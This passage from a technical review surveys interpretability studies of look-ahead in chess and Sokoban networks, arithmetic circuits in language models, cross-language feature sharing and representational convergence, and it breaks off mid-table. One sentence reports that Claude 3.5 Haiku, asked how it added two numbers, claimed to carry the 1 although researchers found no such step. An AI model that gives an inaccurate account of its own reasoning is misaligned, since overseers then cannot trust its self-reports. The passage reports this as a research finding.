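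The team selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where the rook will land.

To test this, the team changed each position slightly in a way that altered the strong network's choice but barely affected the weak one's. They then patched in activations from the changed position, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square of White's second move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to cut a 50% probability to 13%. The most important other square had an average effect of only 0.55, not counting the square of the first move or the changed square.

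A probe could also read the square of White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a network with random weights. One attention head often carried information from that square back to the square of the first move. In over 10% of puzzles, removing this single connection lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5.

Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles and didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network does. In positions with two good options, disturbing the later moves of one often made the network favor the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven turns ahead, counting both players' turns, though the furthest were hard to read.

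But the mechanism varied with the position. The head that carries information back mattered most when the opponent captured on the square just moved to, and some other patterns of moves didn't depend strongly on any single head. Some heads were more active when checkmate was coming, and others when it wasn't. However, the same patterns triggered the main head whether they came early or late in a sequence, which suggests some reuse. Cruz couldn't determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

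Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, stopping at an intermediate layer gave the right move, but the final output was wrong. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Patching and probing showed that look-ahead was still working.

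The later layers increasingly favored safe positions. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. With the change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than recover answers the network had already found. Still, the results suggest that a preference for safety, useful in most games, can override look-ahead.

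### Sokoban: plans that grow across the board

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game or a search program. Its network's three layers run three times before each move, and the network keeps its internal state between moves.

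Linear probes could predict from this state where the agent would later push each box. Together, the predictions formed paths from boxes to targets, which grew from both ends. The agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. To test whether the plans affected behavior, Bush and colleagues edited the activations to represent a longer route than the agent would normally take. Edits to the last layer made the agent walk the longer way in 98.8% of trials and push a box the longer way in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials.

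Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar agent. The network has sets of activations, called path channels, with one value for each square. A high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. The network builds a plan in five steps:

1. **Start:** The network activates path channels near boxes and targets.
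2. **Extend:** On each pass, small sets of weights lengthen the paths by a few squares, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so paths tend to turn only when they can't go straight.
3. **Prune:** Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend paths also carry these values back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for an alternative.
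4. **Choose:** Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.
5. **Act:** Other channels read the planned direction at the agent's position and pass it on as the next move.

When the team erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels in the same way reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The team found the main parts of the mechanism in four more networks trained from different random starts.

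### What extra computing time does

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that making the agent stand still for six steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%. While the agent waits, its network keeps running and its plan improves. The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait.

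The agent also learned to take extra time to plan. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, despite a small penalty for every step. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at similar times in other levels, and forcing the agent to wait six steps eliminated about three quarters of the early circles.

The procedure also works on boards larger than those used in training, within limits. The network's output module worked only for boards of the training size, so the 2024 team replaced it to test larger ones. The modified agent solved some of them, but it solved simple zigzag mazes only up to 15 by 15 squares, and extra time didn't help with longer ones. In the 2025 study, multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level, so the limit may have come partly from signals fading along a path, not from the procedure itself.

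The 2025 team argues that the agent is a learned optimizer of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described. But the 2024 team found no sign, though with low confidence, that the network gives each complete plan a value and picks the best one. In the mechanism described in 2025, the network usually settles on a shorter route because that route connects the box to the target first. So although the network plans, it may not compare plans against an explicit objective.

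### Why the three networks differ

| | Othello | Chess | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training goal | Predict the next move in random games | Match the moves favored by a search | Earn reward for solving levels |
| Input | List of past moves | Current board | Current board |
| Need for look-ahead | None | High in some positions | High |
| Layers run in sequence for each move | 8 | 15 | 9, plus stored state |

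In random Othello games, planning ahead doesn't help to predict the next move, so the training goal alone can explain why nobody found planning there, but not why the network computes the current board with so many local rules. A plausible reason for the local rules is the limited number of sequential steps. In a simpler test by Vafa and colleagues, networks had to track a position on a line of five squares, and recurrent networks relied on the true position more than transformers did.

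Planning doesn't require recurrence, however. The chess network isn't recurrent, and both Bush and colleagues and the 2024 Sokoban team found plans in a Sokoban agent without recurrence. The Sokoban networks also apply the same weights at every square, which probably helps because a rule for extending a path then works across the whole board, whereas the Othello network has to learn a pattern separately for each place. The three cases differ in too many ways to show how much each factor matters.

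### Planning built on heuristics

The chess and Sokoban networks plan partly by using narrow rules. The Sokoban agent extends a path by repeatedly applying a simple rule about neighboring squares. In the chess network, Jenner and colleagues found attention heads that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They took the heads for the piece that makes White's second move and blocked information from the square it moves to. This sharply reduced the network's preference for the right first move. The network seems to use these heads to compute what a piece could do after a future move.

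None of these studies shows planning replacing earlier heuristics. The chess results show that heuristics still compete with look-ahead in a fully trained network. In Sokoban, the benefit of extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million training steps. With further training, it persisted on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect the agent was learning better heuristics for when to think.

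## Two-number arithmetic inside language models

Each network in the game studies learned a single game, whereas a language model learns arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text. Given "226 − 68 =", it has to produce 158 without writing down any steps. Some researchers describe the model's computation as a collection of heuristics, and others as a compact method that uses angles.

### From the prompt to the answer

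Nikankin and colleagues studied four language models without giving them any extra training in arithmetic. Their main model, Llama3-8B, treats every whole number up to 999 as one token, so "226 − 68 =" has four tokens and the answer has one. To find the circuit, they patched in activations from other prompts, such as "21 + 17 =", one component at a time. They then measured how far the model shifted from 158 toward the other prompt's answer. The circuit works in four steps:

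1. The first feed-forward block adds information about each number. For example, one of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8.
2. Three attention heads copy information to the last position, where the model produces its answer. One copies from the first number, one from the minus sign and one from the second number.
3. From about the middle of the network onward, neurons in the feed-forward blocks respond to patterns in the two numbers or in their difference.
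4. Many of these neurons raise the scores of answers that fit their pattern, and together they favor 158.

One neuron that is active on 226 − 68 responds when the second number is 5 to 25 above a multiple of 50, as 68 is. Later layers can use its output, though the neuron itself doesn't favor particular answers. Another neuron responds when the difference ends in 8, and the neuron for results between 150 and 180 is also active. As with 87 + 71, other neurons then have to distinguish 158 from 168 and 178.

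No single neuron needs to have a large effect. An answer whose score is 2 higher than another's is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. Twenty neurons that each favor 158 over 168 by 0.1 are enough to produce that difference.

When the team replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance across the four basic operations. Each later feed-forward block has about 14,000 neurons, but the 200 most important ones in each block were enough. The model uses partly different neurons for each operation. Of all the neurons that matter for at least one of two operations, only about 54% matter for both.

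### Testing whether the rules produce the answers

To classify the neurons, Nikankin and colleagues listed types of rules, such as a result within a certain range, a certain digit in a certain place, or two equal numbers. If 1,000 questions fit a rule, for example, a neuron matched the rule when at least 600 of them were among the 1,000 questions that activated the neuron most. For neurons that favor particular answers, the researchers ranked the questions by both the neuron's activity and how much it raised the right answer's score.

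By this test, 91% of the top neurons matched at least one rule. The test is easy to pass, because the team compared each neuron with many rules and one neuron could match several. Most of the important neurons therefore have recognizable patterns, but the rules may not capture everything they do.

Two ablation experiments give stronger evidence. In one, the team removed all the neurons that matched one rule. On questions the rule covered, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%. For addition, it fell to 56% on those questions and to 86% on the others. Accuracy didn't fall to zero because other rules still favored the right answer. The smaller drop on questions the rule didn't cover suggests that the removed neurons also contributed to answers outside their rule.

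In the other experiment, the team took a single question, worked out which rules should apply to it, removed the neurons that best matched those rules, and checked whether the answer changed. This did much more damage than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. A list of rules can therefore predict which neurons a given answer depends on.

The model's errors seem to come from imprecise rules rather than missing ones. When the team compared 50 correct answers with 50 errors, the questions the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons' total push toward the right answer was slightly weaker. Some neurons fail to respond to questions that their rule should cover, and others respond but barely raise the right answer's score.

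### Longer training and a larger model

Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 training steps to see whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism or were being replaced by a later one. They started at step 23,000, the first checkpoint with good arithmetic performance, and ended at step 143,000, the end of training.

The final heuristic neurons emerged gradually during training. At each checkpoint, neurons that would keep their role until the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. The rest came from heuristics that later faded. However, the model depended on heuristics throughout training. At every checkpoint, removing 25 neurons that matched a question from each layer brought accuracy close to zero.

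This is the most direct evidence on how arithmetic heuristics change during pretraining, and it shows no switch like the one in modular addition. But even at the end of training, Pythia-6.9B answered only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions correctly. It answered 75% of divisions correctly, but the answer to half of the division questions was 0. The study therefore can't show whether a general algorithm would replace the heuristics in a model that mastered the task. It also leaves out the first 23,000 training steps, so it can't rule out a different mechanism before then.

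The team repeated the question-by-question ablation in Llama3-70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama3-8B. Removing the matching neurons again did far more damage than removing others. Both models answered 97% of additions correctly, but the larger one was better at multiplication (99% compared with 84%) and worse at division (73% compared with 92%).

The larger model therefore still depends on neurons that respond to narrow patterns. The ablations don't show whether it has more rules, broader rules or more precise ones. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that it has a more sophisticated collection of rules, perhaps because of newer training methods as well as its size.

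### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different description by starting with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In all three models, nine values describe much of what the activations contain about a number $a$:

$$a,\qquad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\qquad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

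As in the modular-addition networks, each number $a$ has a position on several circles. Numbers that are $T$ apart share a point on the circle with period $T$. Each number also has a position along a straight line, determined by the value of $a$. This stretches each circle into a spiral, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a helix.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether GPT-J uses the helix by running the model on a sum with one number changed, then patching in activations for the original number. Patching in the model's own activations raised the score of the original sum's answer by up to 8.34. Activations rebuilt from the helix alone raised it by up to 7.21, while a polynomial with the same number of terms reached only 3.09. Removing the helix from a layer's activations hurt performance about as much as removing all of that layer's activations.

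GPT-J then appears to add the numbers in much the same way as the small modular-addition networks. Attention heads copy the two helices to the last position, feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the blocks combine the two helices. When they replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with a formula that used only the helices, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance.

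The circles also help explain the errors. Suppose a model scored answers as the modular-addition network does, with equal weight on each circle. For 87 + 71, it would give these scores:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 157 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 148 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
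| 58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

An answer that is off by 10 is much closer to being chosen than one that is off by 1. More than 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. A failure to carry could also make an answer 10 too small, but these errors were no more common on sums that needed a carry. The circles in the table can't distinguish 158 from 58 at all, so a model needs other information to tell them apart, such as the linear part of the helix.

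Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers using only the straight line that best fitted GPT-J's activations. The fit was very close, but fewer than 20% of sums below 100 came out right, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. They suggest that the circles guard against the line's small imprecisions.

### One addition mechanism for several tasks

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same mechanism for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model turns August into 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 into February, rather than moving around a circle of 12 months.

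To show this, they copied part of the activations in layer 18 from one task to another. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer "February" to questions about months. Conversely, activations from the question about August made it answer 14 to an unrelated sum. Sometimes it answered 114 instead, as we might expect if the model relied mainly on circles where numbers 100 apart share the same point.

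Addition depends on 28 neurons in that layer, about 0.2% of its total. Separate groups of these neurons each compute the sum for one period. For 6 + 8, the group for period 5 needs only the remainders 1 and 3, which add up to 4. The group for period 10 also gives 4, the remainder when 14 is divided by 10. The same neurons do this in all four tasks. In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire, the company behind this work, attributes the reuse to limited parameters, which is also one of the theoretical arguments for consolidation.

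But the evidence that the circles control the answers is incomplete, because Feucht and colleagues had to make the signal ten times stronger than usual to change an answer by moving a number around its circles. The model also sometimes added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. For the months questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October (a sum of 30), 63% of the transfers to addition showed that it had computed the right sum.

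*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) reports that arithmetic problems written as symbols, words and code also share a compact set of heuristic neurons in three Llama models.

### A rough sum and an exact last digit

In 2025, researchers found a related division of labor in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model works along two paths at once. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses a memorized table of single-digit sums, in which 6 and 9 give an answer ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

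When the researchers suppressed the internal signal for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. It still estimated the size of the answer correctly but got the last digit wrong. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the 1, although the researchers had found no such step.

The network has a memorized table because a single neuron can't respond only to pairs with a given sum, such as 5, if each number contributes separately to its input. A neuron adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because these pairs contain the same four numbers and their contributions have the same combined total. The network therefore first needs neurons for particular combinations, and later neurons can then gather the combinations that have the same sum.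 So even a network with a general method for addition may need narrow rules as intermediate steps.

This method replaces carrying with estimation, which limits how large the sums can be. The estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum to pick out the right number among those with the same last digit. That allows an error of about 5% for a sum near 100, but only 0.005% for a sum near 100,000. To add longer numbers, a network would need exact information about more digits.

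### One method or many rules

The accounts based on separate rules and on circles overlap, because a rule can act like a wave. A rule for results that end in 8 acts like a wave with period 10 that peaks at 8, 18, 28 and so on, and a rule for even numbers acts like a wave with period 2. The neuron that responds when the second number is 5 to 25 above a multiple of 50 looks like the top of a wave with period 50. Researchers will therefore see separate rules if they examine neurons one at a time and circles if they examine the activations together. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found connect these two levels.

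The match isn't complete. A neuron that responds when two numbers are equal doesn't fit the wave description of a sum, and neither do the signals in Claude 3.5 Haiku for numbers that start with particular digits. Nikankin and colleagues regard wave-like features as one part of a larger set of heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the method they describe may be one of several a model uses. The helix of the sum explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they think it probably uses a modified method. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) calls a unified account of arithmetic in language models an open problem.

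Kantamneni and Tegmark found the circles in the fully trained version of the same Pythia model. The slow growth in heuristic neurons could therefore mean that the model was collecting separate rules, or that it was making one circular method more precise. Measuring the circles at each checkpoint could help distinguish these, but neither team did so.

For addition within the tested range, the circles come close to a general algorithm. One short formula covers all 10,000 pairs, and the same few neurons are used in several tasks. But high accuracy on these pairs is weak evidence of generality, because pretraining text probably contains many of them. A model's accuracy can also vary greatly with the range of numbers and the prompt. GPT-J answered 80.5% of sums correctly when the numbers were below 100 and the prompt asked for only a number, but 23% when the numbers went up to 300 and the prompt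 had no instruction.

These results also depend on how the models divide numbers into tokens. The school method works on separate digits, but a model that reads 226 as one token has to recover the digits first and then produce all the digits of the answer at once. Nikankin and colleagues note that models with one token per digit might work differently. Gemma-2-9B is one such model, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that it must have some additional way of combining the digits.

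### Comparing quantities

A similar ambiguity arises when language models compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Sasaki and colleagues, whose two crude cues predicted models' preferences on close comparisons, write the correct rule as a sum of two differences:

$$M = \left(\log r_1 - \log r_2\right) + \left(\log s_1 - \log s_2\right)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numerals, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of the units. The first quantity is larger if $M$ is positive. In base-10 logarithms, the numerals 110 and 1.2 contribute about 1.96, and the units contribute −2. $M$ is therefore about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

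Accuracy fell as $M$ approached zero in all seven models tested, from the smallest (4 billion parameters) to the largest (32 billion).

The team then looked for parts of the activations that represented the difference in numerals and the difference in units. Replacing these parts with values from other questions changed the models' answers in the expected direction more reliably than replacing parts that represented each quantity on a common scale. This suggests the models compare the numerals and the units separately, without first converting both quantities to the same unit.

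But separate comparisons don't have to be heuristics. A model that calculated both differences exactly and added them would always be right, and the team used this exact sum to decide which answer each replacement should produce. The evidence for heuristics comes mainly from how well the two crude cues worked on close comparisons. Sasaki and colleagues caution that this doesn't rule out exact computation alongside the cues. A model could have the right structure for the exact rule but represent the two differences too coarsely to get close cases right.

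## The same task in other languages and formats: whether larger models share more machinery

A language model might use one mechanism to work out both 44 + 22 and "forty-four plus twenty-two", or a separate one for each. If models replace separate heuristics with general algorithms as they grow, larger models should use the same parts for more versions of a task.

### Numerals and number words

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The models came from six families and had between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters.

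To find the feed-forward neurons that a model used, the team paired each problem with a version that had the opposite signs, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, and recorded the model's own answer to each. Each neuron $i$ then received the score

$$(a_i - a_i')\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

where $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are its activity on the two versions, and $M$ measures how strongly the model prefers its answer to the first version over its answer to the second. A neuron scores high if its activity differs between the versions and the difference pushes the model toward the first answer. The method never uses the correct answer, so it also works on problems the model gets wrong.

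The circuit for each format was the 1% of neurons with the highest average scores. The overlap between two circuits is the number of neurons in both, divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits have 1,000 neurons each and share 253 of them, the overlap is 253 / 1,747, or 0.145. Two random selections of 1% of the neurons would have an overlap of about 0.005.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeral circuit | Share of the circuit in common | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
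|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% | 0.47 (not significant) |

Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their numeral circuit were better at adding in English. Size could explain some of this correlation, since larger models might share more neurons and also calculate better for other reasons. The study doesn't separate out the effect of size in its main analysis or appendices, so it doesn't show that overlap grows with size.

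Comparing questions within a single model, however, rules out size as an explanation. In 12 of the 13 models, the English questions answered correctly drew significantly more on the numeral circuit than those answered incorrectly. When a question barely engaged that circuit, the answer was almost always wrong, but engaging it didn't guarantee a right answer. The team also patched the numeral circuit's activity from one version of a problem into the other. This shifted the model's preference more on the questions it had answered correctly, which is evidence that the circuit affects the answers.

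### Symbols, stories and code

A model that fails in one format may be using the wrong circuit, or it may be using the right circuit with poor input. Naganna and colleagues tried to distinguish these two causes in three Llama models, with arithmetic problems written as symbols, as short stories and as Python code. For each format, they found the most important late-layer neurons, using only problems the model had solved. The overlap between all three sets of neurons was highest when they kept the top 50 to 100 per layer, and fell when they added less important ones.

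They then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, this corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction failures and 80–85% of multiplication failures. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from a separate circuit. The experiment shows that the rest of the network can use these neurons' output in any of the formats. But the copied activity came from a run that had already worked out the answer, so the repair may work partly by supplying that answer, and it doesn't show where the failed run went wrong.

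This study also compares model sizes. The team checked which kinds of heuristic each shared neuron matched, such as a range of results or a last digit, and whether it matched the same kinds in all three formats:

| Operation | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 36.0% | 44.3% | 53.9% |
| Subtraction | 7.9% | 14.5% | 23.5% |
| Multiplication | 16.7% | 15.2% | 20.1% |
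| Division | 6.0% | 18.5% | 24.8% |

Randomly shuffling the labels would give only 4–5% for addition at every size. So the neurons that the formats share seem to behave more consistently in larger models, although the figure for multiplication doesn't rise steadily. The comparison covers only three models, and the two smaller ones belong to a later release, so the models differ in more than size. The labels may also be more consistent only because the larger model's neurons match the heuristics more cleanly.

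### Features shared between languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the team trained a replacement network that imitates the model's feed-forward blocks using features, which are units that more often correspond to one recognizable concept.

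They gave each model the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese and listed the features that became active anywhere in each version. For each pair of versions, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either, as with the arithmetic circuits. If 300 features are active in English and 300 in French, with 100 in common, the result is 100 / 500, or 0.2. As a baseline, they made the same comparison between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

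The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and small at the beginning and end of the network, where the model processes particular words. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model did. The increase was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet.

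Other experiments show that shared features affect what the model writes. When asked for the opposite of "small", the model used many of the same features in all three languages, some for smallness and others for opposites. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in whichever language the question was in, though the new features had to be six times as active as usual.

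This is the most direct evidence that a larger language model shares more, but it comes from two models, which may differ in more than size. Each model also needs its own replacement network, and one may divide concepts more finely than the other. Sharing between languages is also incomplete, since the shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are connected more strongly to English words than to words in other languages. But sharing doesn't seem to require English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, a 2025 study that retrained models on different mixtures of languages, found shared circuits even without English or any other dominant language.

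### Whether models converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the broader claim that different models come to represent the world in the same way. It gives three reasons to expect this: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks are biased toward simple solutions. The second reason doesn't always hold for mechanisms, because extra width often pushed models toward lookup rather than a general method in the experiments on learning from prompts.

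Huh and colleagues compared models by checking which items each one treats as similar. Given 1,024 captioned pictures, a vision model picks the ten pictures most similar to one of them, and a language model picks the ten captions most similar to that picture's caption. If two of the chosen captions belong to chosen pictures, the score is 0.2, and the final score is the average over all 1,024 pictures. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Better language models also agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16. The researchers leave open whether this counts as strong agreement.

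Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that size alone can inflate some of these similarity scores. Wider layers look more alike by chance on many measures. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match, which researchers usually report, tends to be higher by chance. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions, repeated the whole comparison many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data usually gave.

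After this correction, the correlation between language ability and one common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbor measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

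Even the agreement on neighbors may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million, and the agreement score between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With few items, both models may match a picture of a car with the only other car. With millions, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data didn't show this drop. The paper also found that agreement rose as language models improved, but leveled off for recent ones.

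The models may still share some structure despite the drop, because the larger test requires finer agreement. The ten nearest items out of 15 million are much closer than the ten nearest out of 1,024, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of the drop to this difference. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of items, the score stayed stable.

This is only indirect evidence about consolidation. Two models can represent the same items as similar even if each uses many separate mechanisms, and the similarities can also match because both models learned the same heuristics.

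### Whether training leaves fractured representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network's performance can improve without its internal organization improving. They call a representation fractured if the network has several disconnected mechanisms for something one mechanism could do, and entangled if changing one behavior also disturbs unrelated ones.

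The main example is a network that draws a single picture of a skull. It takes a pixel's position and outputs its color, so researchers can display every neuron's activity as a picture too. The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose which pictures to "breed". Its neurons showed left-right symmetry from early layers onward, and changing some single weights opened the mouth or closed an eye. The team then used gradient descent to train a network with the same layout to copy the picture. The copy looked the same, but the new network's neurons showed irregular patches with no clear symmetry before the output, and changing a weight distorted the skull.

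This proves that very different mechanisms can produce identical outputs. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the second network was trained to fit only one picture and saw every pixel of it. Nothing in its training required a rule that would work for other skulls. Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis to models trained on many tasks, so the two views conflict less than they seem.

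For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely partly on inconsistent behavior. GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as nine things in three out of three trials, but it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as ten animals every time. They take this as a sign of separate mechanisms for adding, but Naganna and colleagues' results suggest that a shared mechanism with poor input could also produce such errors. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that its mechanisms for adding may have merged, or that separate mechanisms may have come to cover more cases. They suggest training one network on more and more skulls to see whether it eventually learns symmetry.

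In a follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) reduced the disorder by training a second network to compress the first network's activity and penalizing the first when its activity was hard to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular neurons than one trained conventionally. On division modulo 97, a transformer trained with both this penalty and weight decay grokked in about a twelfth of the training steps it needed with weight decay alone.

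The comparison transformer in that experiment, trained without the penalty, also developed regular patterns eventually. Conventional training therefore doesn't always leave a network fractured. It left the butterfly network irregular, but it slowly reached an organized solution on modular division.

### Shared heuristics

Even if larger models share more parts, those parts may be heuristics. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a table of single-digit sums, which includes a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in tables of costs, astronomical measurements and academic references. In one reference, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for two numbers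 ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

This feature is widely used, but it gives only the last digit, and only for one pair of digits. Naganna and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3-8B, where 594 of the 784 neurons used for addition in all three formats matched a known type of heuristic. A model can therefore reuse the same machinery in different settings without acquiring a general algorithm.

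Overlap can also underestimate sharing. Makou and colleagues' copying circuits looked different but worked on one another's inputs. De Varda and colleagues caution that their measure identifies which neurons both formats use but not what those neurons compute. Comparing errors could help, because formats that share a heuristic should also share its mistakes. If a model reads number words correctly but adds them with the same imprecise rules it uses for numerals, it should get many of the same sums wrong in both formats.

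## Multi-digit multiplication and written-out reasoning

In the arithmetic experiments discussed so far, language models had to answer immediately. A model can also work through a problem in a written chain of thought, much as a person would multiply two four-digit numbers on paper. The written steps might then follow a general algorithm, while the network's weights hold only narrow rules for producing each step.

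### One long multiplication

Take 8331 × 5015. Counting from the right, each digit of the answer comes from the products of certain pairs of digits, plus a carry:

| Column | Products of digits | Carry in | Running total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3×5 + 1×1 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 | 1 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
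| 5 | 8×1 + 3×0 + 3×5 | 4 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 6 | 8×0 + 3×5 | 2 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 7 | 8×5 | 1 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The answer is 41,779,965. Each row requires only single-digit products, a short sum and a carry, so each step is easy for a model that writes out the rows. If the model doesn't write them out, the fifth digit from the right depends on 13 products, and the leftmost digit, which models usually write first, depends on all 16. The network has to compute that first digit in one pass through a fixed number of layers, however long the numbers are.

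### What one pass can compute

A transformer can do many calculations in parallel in each layer, but it can't add layers for a longer input. Earlier proofs showed that one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers whose gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, one pass can't solve some tasks whose steps have to follow one another. Examples are simulating a finite-state machine, which moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols, and deciding whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets.

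Written steps remove this limit because each new token requires another pass, which can build on what the earlier passes wrote. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps for an input of length $n$:

| Written steps | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
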